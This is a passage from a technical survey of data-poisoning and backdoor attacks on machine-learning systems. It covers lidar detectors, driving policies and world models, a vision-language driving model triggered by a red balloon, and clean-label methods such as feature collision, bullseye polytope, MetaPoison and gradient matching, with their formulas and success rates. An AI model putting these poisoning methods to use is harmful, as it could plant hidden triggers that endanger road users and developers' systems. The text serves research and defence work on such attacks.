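*Mirage* (Parsons, 2026) describes a clean-label attack on lidar detectors, which requires no deleted boxes, false labels or knowledge of the victim's model. On PointPillars, the detector that the victim car used in the shared-lidar simulation, the attack caused objects with the trigger to be classified as the attacker's chosen class 73 per cent of the time. Poisons made up 0.5 per cent of the training set, and ordinary detection suffered little. The tests used benchmark datasets and measured misclassification. This alone is usually less dangerous than failing to detect an object, because a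 car that mistook a lorry for a van would probably still brake for it.

### Rewarding the wrong move

A poisoned policy chooses the wrong manoeuvre itself, with no separate planner to correct it. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave what they believe was the first demonstration of such poisoning, in six Atari video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen. Schneier (2019), in *Manipulating Machine Learning Systems by Manipulating Training Data*, quotes one of the researchers, who gives the example of a score that jumps whenever the patch appears and the character moves right, so that the program learns to move right when the patch appears.

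The details are less simple, because the learning method compares actions with one another. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the program expects after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the average over the actions it might take there. The policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability, and training updates its parameters by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s),\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

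Training makes an action more likely only if it does better than average. If the attacker gave a reward of 1 for every action when the patch was present, the expected reward $V$ would also rise to 1, the advantage $A$ would fall to 0 and the program would learn no preference. Kiourti and colleagues therefore made the program take the attacker's chosen action in half of the poisoned situations and rewarded it with 1. In the other half, they made it take a different action and gave a reward of −1. If later rewards are ignored, $V$ is then about 0, so $A$ is about 1 for the chosen action and −1 for the others.

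Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training situations, or 0.025 per cent, was enough to make the programs take the chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was on the screen. In the game Breakout, the poisoned program lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive screens with the patch, compared with 723 for a normal program. Without the patch, it played about as well as the normal one. An attacker who could alter only the screens and rewards, and not the program's actions, did almost as much damage, making the program lose a life after an average of 26 screens.

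The tiny percentage still amounts to twenty thousand poisoned examples, which is a large number. The attacker must also control the rewards, which a car developer would normally set itself. An Atari program picks from a short list of moves, whereas a car's steering angle can take any value. Kiourti and colleagues thought the attack would extend to such cases but did not test this.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, tested backdoor attacks in a driving simulator on policies trained on a fixed set of recorded drives. The trigger is the behaviour of other traffic, such as two cars overtaking at the same moment, one on each side. Earlier research had used the path of a nearby car to mislead the module that predicts where that car will go. In this study, the driving policy learned to swerve left or brake suddenly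 when the trigger appeared.

The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the drives, changing the car's recorded action and the reward in each. They tested the policy in a simulator, where it drove and had to respond to its own mistakes. The main measure was the share of 100 drives that failed to reach the destination. On the easiest roads, the clean policy never failed, and the poisoned policy failed only when the trigger appeared, which was two cars overtaking it together. It then failed every time. On the hardest roads, the clean policy failed in 18 per cent of drives, and the poisoned policy failed in 100 per cent with the trigger. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while another overtook, caused failure in 56 per cent of drives on those roads.

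The result also depended on how the policy learned. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded drives, failed in 90 per cent of easy drives with the trigger and 33 per cent without it. On the hardest roads, where it already drove badly, it failed in 31 per cent with the trigger and 35 per cent without it. The trigger still changed how the policy drove, increasing its average distance from a clean policy's path nearly twelvefold.

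At first, a single overtaking car also set off the backdoor, which would have exposed it in ordinary traffic. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added an equal number of drives that showed the correct response to similar but harmless traffic. If their figure of 10 per cent covers only the drives with the trigger, the attacker supplied about twice that share. The simulator gave the policy a summary of nearby traffic, so the policy never had to find the overtaking cars in raw camera or lidar data.

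### Models that describe or predict the road

Vision-language driving models give instructions in words. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon in the scene made one of these models output an instruction to accelerate suddenly 92 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 0.3 per cent of cases. The tests used recorded images, and the attacker both prepared the data and tuned the model. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti, and triggers that work across languages, against a model that answers questions about 1,000 recorded driving scenes. It counted an attack as successful when the model produced the attacker's chosen text. Both studies measured the model's text output, and whether a car would accelerate depends on the software that reads that text.

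A driving world model needs no human annotator, because the later frames of a recording serve as the label for the earlier ones. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) exploited this in *BadDreamer* to poison such a model. They took eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and edited an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames. They left the last four unchanged, so the rider vanished halfway through. A model trained on these clips learns to predict that such a rider will soon disappear.

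The world model $F$ turns recent camera frames $X$ into predicted frames $\hat X$ and an internal summary $H$. A second model $G$ uses the summary and a route command $c$ to produce the car's path $\hat A$:

$$(H,\hat X)=F(X),\qquad \hat A=G(H,c)$$

Shuai and colleagues trained $G$ only on genuine paths, so any effect on the path had to come through $H$. The table shows the results when the rider appeared in all four frames given to the model.

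| Poisoned share of training clips | Rider missing from every predicted frame | Path continues forward when the car should give way | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The first row shows that even a clean system ignored the rider in about one case in eight. The backdoor was also imprecise. With 5 per cent poison, a rider in blue produced both errors in 24.6 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent, so a developer who tested the system with ordinary cyclists might notice something wrong. All these errors were in planned paths, which the researchers compared with recorded scenes; no car, real or simulated, followed them.

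Poison can also make a world model worse in general. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked simulated robots whose world models had been trained on a million clean records and were then updated with 5,000 more. Each record holds a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The attacker changed the situation that followed in 10 per cent of the update records, using gradient matching, a technique from attacks on image classifiers. A simulated dog's running score fell from 637 to 478, and a simulated humanoid's walking score fell from 868 to 775.

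TRIM, the defence that had worked well on house prices, made the attack on the humanoid stronger. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned records caused TRIM to discard clean ones. Their main experiments assumed that the attacker had the victim's model, which an outsider rarely has unless the developer has published it.

### Closed datasets and outside suppliers

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. The main objection to treating the results as a practical threat is that an attacker might not be able to do the same to a carmaker. Alina Oprea, one of the researchers behind the attack on house prices, said in The Economist's *It doesn’t take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (2023) that developers usually train safety-critical systems on closed datasets that human workers curate and label, and that poisoned data would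 be noticed there.

The objection is strong. A carmaker that records its own data knows which vehicle made each recording and can go back to the original. An outsider cannot add to such a dataset by posting pictures online. Many of the poisons above would also look wrong to anyone who examined them, because a rider vanishes between two frames, a car swerves for no reason, or a lane boundary runs across the road. If 5 per cent of clips are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will include at least one poisoned clip more than 99 per cent of the time.

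Attacks that use fewer poisoned images are harder to catch. A random sample of 100 of Han and colleagues' images would include none of their 20 poisoned ones more than half the time. In the version of the attack that exploits image scaling, an inspector could look at a poisoned image and see nothing wrong.

People outside the carmaker may also label a closed dataset. Han and colleagues describe this as common among developers of self-driving cars, and Chen and colleagues give examples: the makers of nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI with labelling, and the makers of BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These examples show that outside labelling is normal in the field, but because they are research datasets, they don't show how any particular carmaker checks the work. An annotator who draws boxes could carry out a disappearance attack,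 but could not normally change a car's recorded steering, which Chen and colleagues' attack requires.

Automatic labels remove one of the checks that Oprea relies on. No one has to look at the later frames of a clip before a world model learns from them, so Shuai and colleagues' poisons could use genuine camera frames as their labels. This makes poisons easier to miss, but inserting them is no easier because someone still has to edit the earlier frames.

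Attackers could also poison data collected from vehicles already in use. Hu and colleagues consider a developer who regularly updates a model with recordings from deployed robots, and an attacker who has broken into the logging software or the service that gathers the recordings. They assume this arrangement rather than documenting it at a carmaker. Their attack weakened as the update grew while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed, so one compromised car in a large fleet would probably have little influence unless the developer gave its recordings unusual weight.

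Reused models can carry poison from datasets that the carmaker never sees. Shuai and colleagues began with a published world model and write that developers often adapt such models from public versions or outside recordings. The American sign detector described earlier kept part of its backdoor after retraining on clean Swedish signs. Oprea's argument therefore applies best to attacks by strangers on the internet. It is weaker for attacks by dishonest suppliers or employees, and it doesn't cover models that were already poisoned when the carmaker downloaded them.

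### Several sensors, repeated frames and maps

If an attacker poisons one component, other parts of the car may correct its errors. A lidar might detect a pedestrian that the camera software has missed. This protection is strongest if a separately trained model processes each sensor's data and the car brakes when either model finds an obstacle. An attacker would then have to poison both training sets and make one trigger work on both sensors. The drawback of this design is that the car would brake unnecessarily more often.

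Many systems instead feed all the sensors into one learned model, which poisoned training data can cause to combine them incorrectly. *BadFusion* (2024) poisoned such a model with a trigger that appears only in the camera image and changed the objects it detected from the combined camera and lidar data. *MOBA* used a lidar trigger that also works on fused models while the camera images stay clean. These results show that adding a second sensor does not by itself prevent such attacks, but neither paper tested a car that compares independent detectors.

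Checking several frames helps against random errors. Suppose a detector misses a car in 70 per cent of frames, and the tracking software keeps track of the car if the detector finds it in at least one frame out of five. If the misses were independent, the software would lose the car only 17 per cent of the time, since $0.7^5\approx0.17$. But a trigger stays on the car across frames, so the misses are not independent and the figure could be much closer to 70 per cent. In Shuai and colleagues' tests with 5 per cent poison, the rider disappeared from the prediction 92.5 per cent of the time when he was in all four input frames, and 78.4 per cent when the test also included clips that showed him in only some.

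A car could use a stored map to detect that its lane detector has reported a left-hand bend where the road turns right, or to correct a stop sign that its camera has misread. The map can't show a cyclist or a stopped car, so it offers little protection against disappearance attacks. Han and colleagues don't describe a map check on their vehicles, so their crash doesn't show that a car with one would also have left the road.

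None of these studies reports anyone poisoning a production vehicle. The closest case is the research vehicle that hit the trees, whose lane detector the researchers had poisoned themselves. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as examples of unreliable vision systems, but they don't attribute either to an attack.

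## One correctly labelled image that changes the verdict on another

A backdoor attacker has to get the trigger into the picture at the right moment, which is sometimes impossible. A guard at an entrance, for example, can make visitors take off their glasses before they face the camera. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs no trigger. Adding one correctly labelled photograph to the training set changed a network's answer on another, unaltered photograph.

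The paper's strongest attack applies to transfer learning in which the developer freezes every layer of a trained network except the last and retrains that layer on a small new dataset. The attacker needs to know the frozen network but not the new dataset. An outsider could plausibly know the network, because many developers start from the same few published ones.

### Matching the target's features

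The last layer of a frozen network classifies a picture from its features alone, so two pictures with nearly the same features usually get the same answer. A feature collision exploits this. As in the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters a picture of one thing until its features nearly match those of a picture of something else.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The fish is the target $t$. The attacker also picks a base image $b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog. If $\phi$ is the function that computes features, the poison $p$ is the picture that solves

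$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The feature distance is small when the network computes nearly the same features for the poison as for the fish. The pixel distance is small when the poison still looks like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this resemblance. The search starts from the dog image. Each round takes a gradient step that reduces the feature distance, then moves every pixel part of the way back towards its original value.

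A picture can keep its appearance while its features change. Suppose a network has a single feature, the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the fish's feature is 100 higher than the dog's. Raising every dog pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level, and lowering the others by one, closes the gap, because 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. With $\beta=0.25$, the best poison changes each pixel by 0.8 of a level and leaves a gap of 20. With $\beta=0.01$, the change is 0.99 of a level and the gap is 1. Nobody would notice either change on a scale of 255 levels.

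The attack is harder on a real network because it must match many features at once. More pixels make it easier, though. Shafahi and colleagues found that the search took fewer rounds with higher-resolution base images.

An honest annotator labels the finished poison "dog", and the developer retrains the last layer. Suppose this layer uses two features, $u$ and $v$. Ordinary dogs lie near $(-1,0)$ and ordinary fish near $(1,0)$, and the clean boundary is the line $u=0$. The target is an unusual fish at $(1,3)$, and the poison is at $(0.9,3)$, on the fish side of the line. Training can correct this apparent mistake by tilting the boundary about 22 degrees, to $u=0.4v$. At $v=3$ the new boundary is at $u=1.2$, so the poison and the target are both now on the dog side. Ordinary dogs and fish are still classified correctly. Training doesn't correct the target's misclassification, because the target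 is not in the training set.

### 1,099 trials with dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3, a network that computes 2,048 features for each picture and had already been trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer on 900 photographs of dogs, 900 of fish and one poison image. They repeated this 1,099 times, each time with a different test photograph as the target.

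The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence in the wrong answer of 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the test photographs, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by 0.4 in the worst case. The poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the training data, so the attack may not depend much on how long the developer trains the model. The attack was just as successful when the researchers limited each pixel's change to two brightness levels.

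Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit to 1,801 examples. Each example adds one condition on the weights, and when there are more weights than conditions, some set of weights fits every label, including the poison's. When they added 900 photographs of cats, the number of weights also rose, because the layer needs a set for each class, and the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried.

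A developer with 100,000 photographs of dogs and fish would have about 50 examples for every weight. The classifier might then leave the poison on the wrong side of the boundary, as the six-number classifier did with its poison at 7, and would probably still classify the target as a fish.

### Altering a picture already in the training set

Shafahi and colleagues chose this task to allow a comparison with an earlier attack. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had estimated how a small change to one training example would alter a network's answer on a test image, without retraining the network to find out. For a training example $z$ with input $x$ and a target $t$, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

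$$-\,\nabla_\theta\ell(t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$, measures how changing each pixel of the training image changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change in gradient into how far the parameters would move, taking all the other examples into account. Multiplying by the gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell(t)$ then gives the effect of this movement on the target's loss. The result is one number per pixel, which the attacker uses to decide whether to make that pixel lighter or darker. Koh and Liang point out that the attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

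The experiment used the same kind of network and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Altering one training photograph changed the answer on 335 of 591 test images, or 57 per cent. Altering two changed it on 77 per cent, and altering ten changed it on all but one.

Training images that the network classified with low confidence were the most useful to alter. Of all the training images, the network was least confident about a photograph that showed both a dog and a fish. By altering this one photograph, Koh and Liang changed the network's classification of 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

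The gap between 57 and 100 per cent overstates the advantage of feature collision, because the two experiments had different rules. Koh and Liang altered a photograph already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added one. Shafahi and colleagues also describe the earlier limit on pixel changes as two brightness levels, but Koh and Liang report a tighter limit, under which each altered image rounds to the same 8-bit values as the original. Saving the poison as an 8-bit image would therefore erase the attack, so Koh and Liang's result is better evidence of how sensitive the network is than of what an attacker could do by posting pictures online. Their method also requires the victim's training data, which feature collision does not.

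### Retraining every layer

Freezing the network helps the attacker because the poison and the target keep the features the attacker computed for them. In the two-level problem, the victim then trains only a single linear layer, whose response is much easier to predict than a whole network's. Developers also tend to use transfer learning when they have little data, so each poison makes up a larger share of the training set.

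Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack without this help by retraining all the layers of a small network, already trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with one poison added. The target was an aeroplane, and the poison was a picture of a frog altered so that the network computed the aeroplane's features for it. After retraining, the poison's features were back among those of ordinary frogs, the target's were still among those of aeroplanes, and the boundary between the two classes had hardly moved.

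The poison exploited a flaw in the early layers, which gave a slightly altered image of a frog the features of an aeroplane. Once these layers could change, training lowered the loss on the poison by correcting the flaw. Retraining only the last layer can't correct the flaw, so it moves the decision boundary instead.

To stop training from separating the poison and the target so easily, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before the search:

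$$b'=0.3\,t+0.7\,b$$

They also used 50 poisons made from 50 different base images. The early layers would now have to separate the target from all these images, which contained some of the target's shapes and colours. In successful attacks, the target's features moved among those of the poisons' class, and the boundary again hardly changed.

With 50 poisons, about 60 per cent of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. This figure comes from 30 trials, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points. In attacks meant to make the network classify aeroplanes as frogs, the success rate was 53 per cent for random targets and 70 per cent for the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. There were too few trials to rule out chance as the cause of this difference, although later research also found that low-confidence targets are easier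 to attack.

In tests on one aeroplane image, the attack failed if the researchers left out the overlay or the search for matching features, or made all the poisons from the same base image. The overlay also makes the attack easier to notice. At 30 per cent strength it is often hard to recognise in such small pictures, but Shafahi and colleagues admit that the frogs did not always look clean. An annotator would still label them as frogs, but somebody who viewed all 50 together might notice the same faint aeroplane in each.

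These experiments started from an already trained network, which is easier to attack than one trained from scratch. The network was also weak, with 74.5 per cent accuracy on clean test images.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision has a further weakness if the attacker doesn't know which network the victim will use. Two networks can compute different features for the same pictures, so a poison that matches the target in the attacker's surrogate model may be far from it in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried making the poisons match the target in many surrogates at once. Each picture then had to meet so many constraints that traces of the target became visible, such as a fish's tail in a photograph of a hook.

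The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons. If a point is a weighted average of other points, a linear classifier gives it the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose three poisons score 1, 2 and 6 for "ship", where any positive score means "ship". A target whose features are the average of the three poisons' features scores 3, so the classifier must also call it a ship. This works for any target inside the shape that has the poisons as its corners, and none of the poisons has to be close to the target.

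The attacker has $m$ surrogate networks with feature functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and looks for $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that solve

$$\min_{p,\,c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}=1$$

Each poison must also stay within a set distance of its base image. The weights $c_{ij}$ in the average can differ from one surrogate to the next. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum.

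Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with 50 frog images as targets and altered ship images as poisons. They retrained the last layer of each victim model on 500 images, of which five were poisoned, making up 1 per cent of the training set and a tenth of its ships. The attacker had 18 surrogate models of six designs, and the eight victim models included two designs that were not among those six. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against every victim, while the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them.

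When the victims retrained every layer, the attack almost always failed. Surrounding the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60 per cent for every victim that shared a design with one of the attacker's surrogate models. The attack still did poorly against GoogLeNet, whose design is quite different from the surrogates'.

### Moving the target to the middle

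*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this method. The quantity being minimised reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the shape, so the search can stop with the target barely inside. Suppose the poisons have a single feature, with values 0 and 10, and the target's value is 0.5. If the target's value is 1 lower in the victim's network and the poisons' values are unchanged, the target lands at −0.5, outside the shape. A target that started at 5 would land at 4 and stay inside.

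Aghakhani and colleagues fixed every weight $c_{ij}$ at $1/k$, so the quantity is zero only when the target is at the average of the poisons. When they tried nine other fixed sets of weights, the attack generally worked better the more equal the weights were, which supports their explanation.

When only the last layer was retrained, this attack's success rate, averaged over the course of the search, was 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope attack's. When every layer was retrained, it was about 27 points higher. Both gains come from a version that averages several random variants of each surrogate. The plain version was much faster than the convex polytope attack because it does not have to search for the weights. It took 47 minutes on average to make five poisons for retraining the last layer, compared with nearly 17 hours. In a later comparison under equal conditions, the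 attack did better than every other attack when only the last layer was retrained.

In shorter searches against retrained last layers, using more poisons also raised the success rate, from 28 per cent with three to 58 per cent with ten. Allowing larger pixel changes made little difference beyond a certain point.

These results depend on the attacker having good surrogates. In the main experiments, the surrogates were trained on the same 48,000 pictures as the victim's network. When the two had no training pictures in common, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time, and the bullseye version was hardly better than the original. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed if the developer starts from a network trained on a public dataset than from one trained on private pictures.

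All these attacks also assume that the attacker has the exact photograph that the network will later classify. A camera at an entrance, however, takes a new picture of each visitor, at a different angle and in different light. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore tried matching the average features of several photographs of one object. They used pictures of 14 cars, taken from all sides, and tested the attack on angles the attacker had not used. With five photographs of the car, the attack succeeded about half the time when the victim retrained only the last layer. That success rate was at least 16 percentage points higher than with one photograph, and the attack needed no more poisons. The cars were turning on the spot, so the test covers changes of angle but hardly any other differences between photographs.

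### Easy and difficult targets

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, includes feature collision and bullseye polytope among its three representative attacks.

The September 2026 version of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested both attacks on particularly easy and difficult targets. The researchers trained clean models from 100 starting points and recorded how confidently each one classified every test image correctly throughout training. From the images that every clean model classified correctly at the end, they chose the 50 with the highest scores as difficult targets and the 50 with the lowest as easy ones. The victim model was a ResNet-18, a common small image network, with all layers frozen except the last. It learned from 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 1 per cent of them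 poisoned, and the attacker knew everything about it.

| Attack | Success on difficult targets | Success on easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Feature collision did far worse here than on dogs and fish, even though this attacker had about 25 poisons instead of one. The size of the pictures may matter more than the number of weights. An Inception-v3 input has about 268,000 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072, so the attacker here had far less room to change the features without visibly changing the picture. A shortage of weights does not explain the difference, because a ResNet-18 has 512 features and its last layer therefore has 5,120 weights for ten classes, about twice the number of training examples.

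The studies described here all attacked convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer. Many developers now fine-tune vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. The success rates above may not apply to these models.

A developer could compute the measure of difficulty without running an attack, use it to find the most vulnerable test images in advance, and check the answers on them by other means. An attacker with similar data could use the same measure to choose a target.

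## Poisoning a network trained from scratch on ImageNet

Feature collision depends on fixed features, which a network trained from scratch does not have. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested published attacks on such networks under the same conditions and found that most of them almost never worked. Two other attacks from 2020 did much better because their design accounts for how training will change the whole network.

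### Six attacks under the same rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated earlier experiments under conditions close to the original ones. Feature collision succeeded 92 per cent of the time, the convex polytope attack 88 per cent and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69 per cent. They then changed one condition at a time. When the victim networks trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images, the success rate fell to 51 per cent for feature collision and 19 per cent for the convex polytope attack. When the victim network had a different design from the attacker's, all three attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Mirroring the target photograph cut feature collision's success rate to 7 per cent.

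Some of the poisons would also have failed an inspection. In one example, feature collision altered a picture of a cat beyond recognition. The researchers also found that poisoning 1 per cent of a small dataset could give quite a different success rate from poisoning 1 per cent of a large one, so attacks tested on datasets of different sizes are hard to compare using only the percentage poisoned.

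They therefore proposed a benchmark with fixed rules. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 training images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. The attacker uses a ResNet-18, and the victims are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. A second test uses TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. It allows 250 poisons, and the victim has the same architecture as the attacker's network. The benchmark selects the targets and the images to alter at random, then uses the same selection for every attack.

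| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 26.0% | 32% |

On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, with 100 trials, gradient matching was the only attack that worked more than occasionally.

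### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues had already poisoned networks trained from scratch with MetaPoison, which the benchmark did not include. MetaPoison works directly on the two-level problem, but follows the victim's training for only two steps. Let $L(\theta,P)$ be the training loss on the clean examples and the poisons $P$ together. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

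$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,P),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,P)$$

and then changes the poisons in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss at $\theta_2$:

$$P\leftarrow P-\beta\,\nabla_P\,\ell\big(f(x_t,\theta_2),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The parameters $\theta_2$ depend on the poisons through two short steps, so the attacker can trace the effect of every pixel. Huang and colleagues averaged this effect over their 24 surrogate networks, each trained for a different length of time so that the poisons would work at any stage of training. After each change to the poisons, they trained each network a little further, restarting it from new random values when it reached the end of the schedule.

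The experiment used ten photographs of birds as targets, with six victim networks trained for each. With 500 altered dog images in the training set, a ResNet20 classified the target bird as a dog 72 per cent of the time. Success rates for the other designs and for a second pair of classes were between 40 and 90 per cent. Feature collision did not succeed at any budget. Poisons made with a ResNet20 also worked more than 70 per cent of the time on victims of other designs, but poisons made with an older design called VGG13 succeeded much less often against a ResNet20.

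An attacker can use the method for any goal that can be written as a loss. In one variation, altered pictures of birds made the network fail to recognise a target bird, much as someone might submit altered photographs of themselves to avoid being recognised later. This worked for all 20 victims, but with a budget of 10 per cent, or 5,000 images, equal to the number of birds in the training set.

MetaPoison's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Making 500 poisons for a small network took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues, who included all five of the method's developers, estimated that the full procedure needs as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training set. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, they estimated it would take more than 500 days on one GPU.

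### Matching the gradient of the mislabelled target

*Witches' Brew*, a less computationally demanding method, imitates the crude attack of adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label. That mislabelled image would contribute a particular gradient at each training step. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction, and training then changes the network much as the mislabelled target would have.

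Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the target would contribute with the wrong label, and $g_P$ the sum of the gradients of the poisons with their correct labels:

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_t,\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_P=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change to the pixels of image $i$. The attacker looks for small changes that minimise

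$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_P\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_P\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The objective does not depend on the size of the gradients because their size changes greatly during training, and no fixed set of images could match it throughout.

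Suppose a network has only two parameters and the mislabelled target's gradient is $(3,4)$. The attacker can alter two pictures of dogs, whose gradients are $(-2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These two gradients sum to $(-1,0)$. The cosine between this sum and the target's gradient is −0.6, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 1.6. A training step on the two pictures with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the parameters by $(0.01,0)$, which raises the attacker's loss by about 0.03.

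After the attacker alters the pixels, the gradients are $(-1,2)$ and $(4,1)$. Their sum is now $(3,3)$, the cosine is 0.99 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.01. The same training step moves the parameters by $(-0.03,-0.03)$ and lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.21. Neither picture's gradient matches the target's well by itself, with cosines of 0.45 and 0.78, but the attack only requires their sum to match.

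Gradient matching can work when the victim trains the whole network because the gradient covers the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the inputs to the last layer. It also takes little compute, because the attacker needs just one trained network, which stays fixed during the search, and computes gradients only for the poisons and the target. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds. In this game, MetaPoison follows the victim's response for a few steps, while gradient matching assumes that the victim has already reached the parameters of a clean network.

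### When ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss

Geiping and colleagues also proved conditions under which a victim who only minimises the training loss $L$ will lower the attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ as well. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradients of the two losses at training step $k$, and let $M$ be a limit on how quickly the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change. A step with learning rate $\alpha_k$ then satisfies

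$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2M\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

The second term on the right is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the third allows for overshooting. The gain is larger, and the attacker's loss falls, if for some fixed $\beta<1$

$$\alpha_kM<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert}$$

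The published proposition has this last fraction upside down, but its proof uses the form given here. If the condition holds and $\cos\gamma_k$ eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero.

The strongest assumption is that the two gradients stay aligned. The attacker aligns them for one set of parameter values, but the victim's network starts from random values the attacker doesn't know and passes through thousands of others during training. The clean images, which make up at least 99 per cent of the data, also contribute to the training gradient, and their contribution usually points the other way. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while training a ResNet-18. On poisoned data the average cosine stayed positive throughout, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

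This measurement supports their explanation, but the proposition doesn't guarantee success even when its assumptions hold. The gradient can also be zero where the loss has levelled off at a high value, with the target still correctly classified. The proof is also limited to plain gradient descent on the whole training set, whereas the victim networks in the experiments were trained on random batches with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

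### Crops and flips

Data augmentation was a serious obstacle at first. The poisons worked every time on a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, but only 32.5 per cent of the time when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images.

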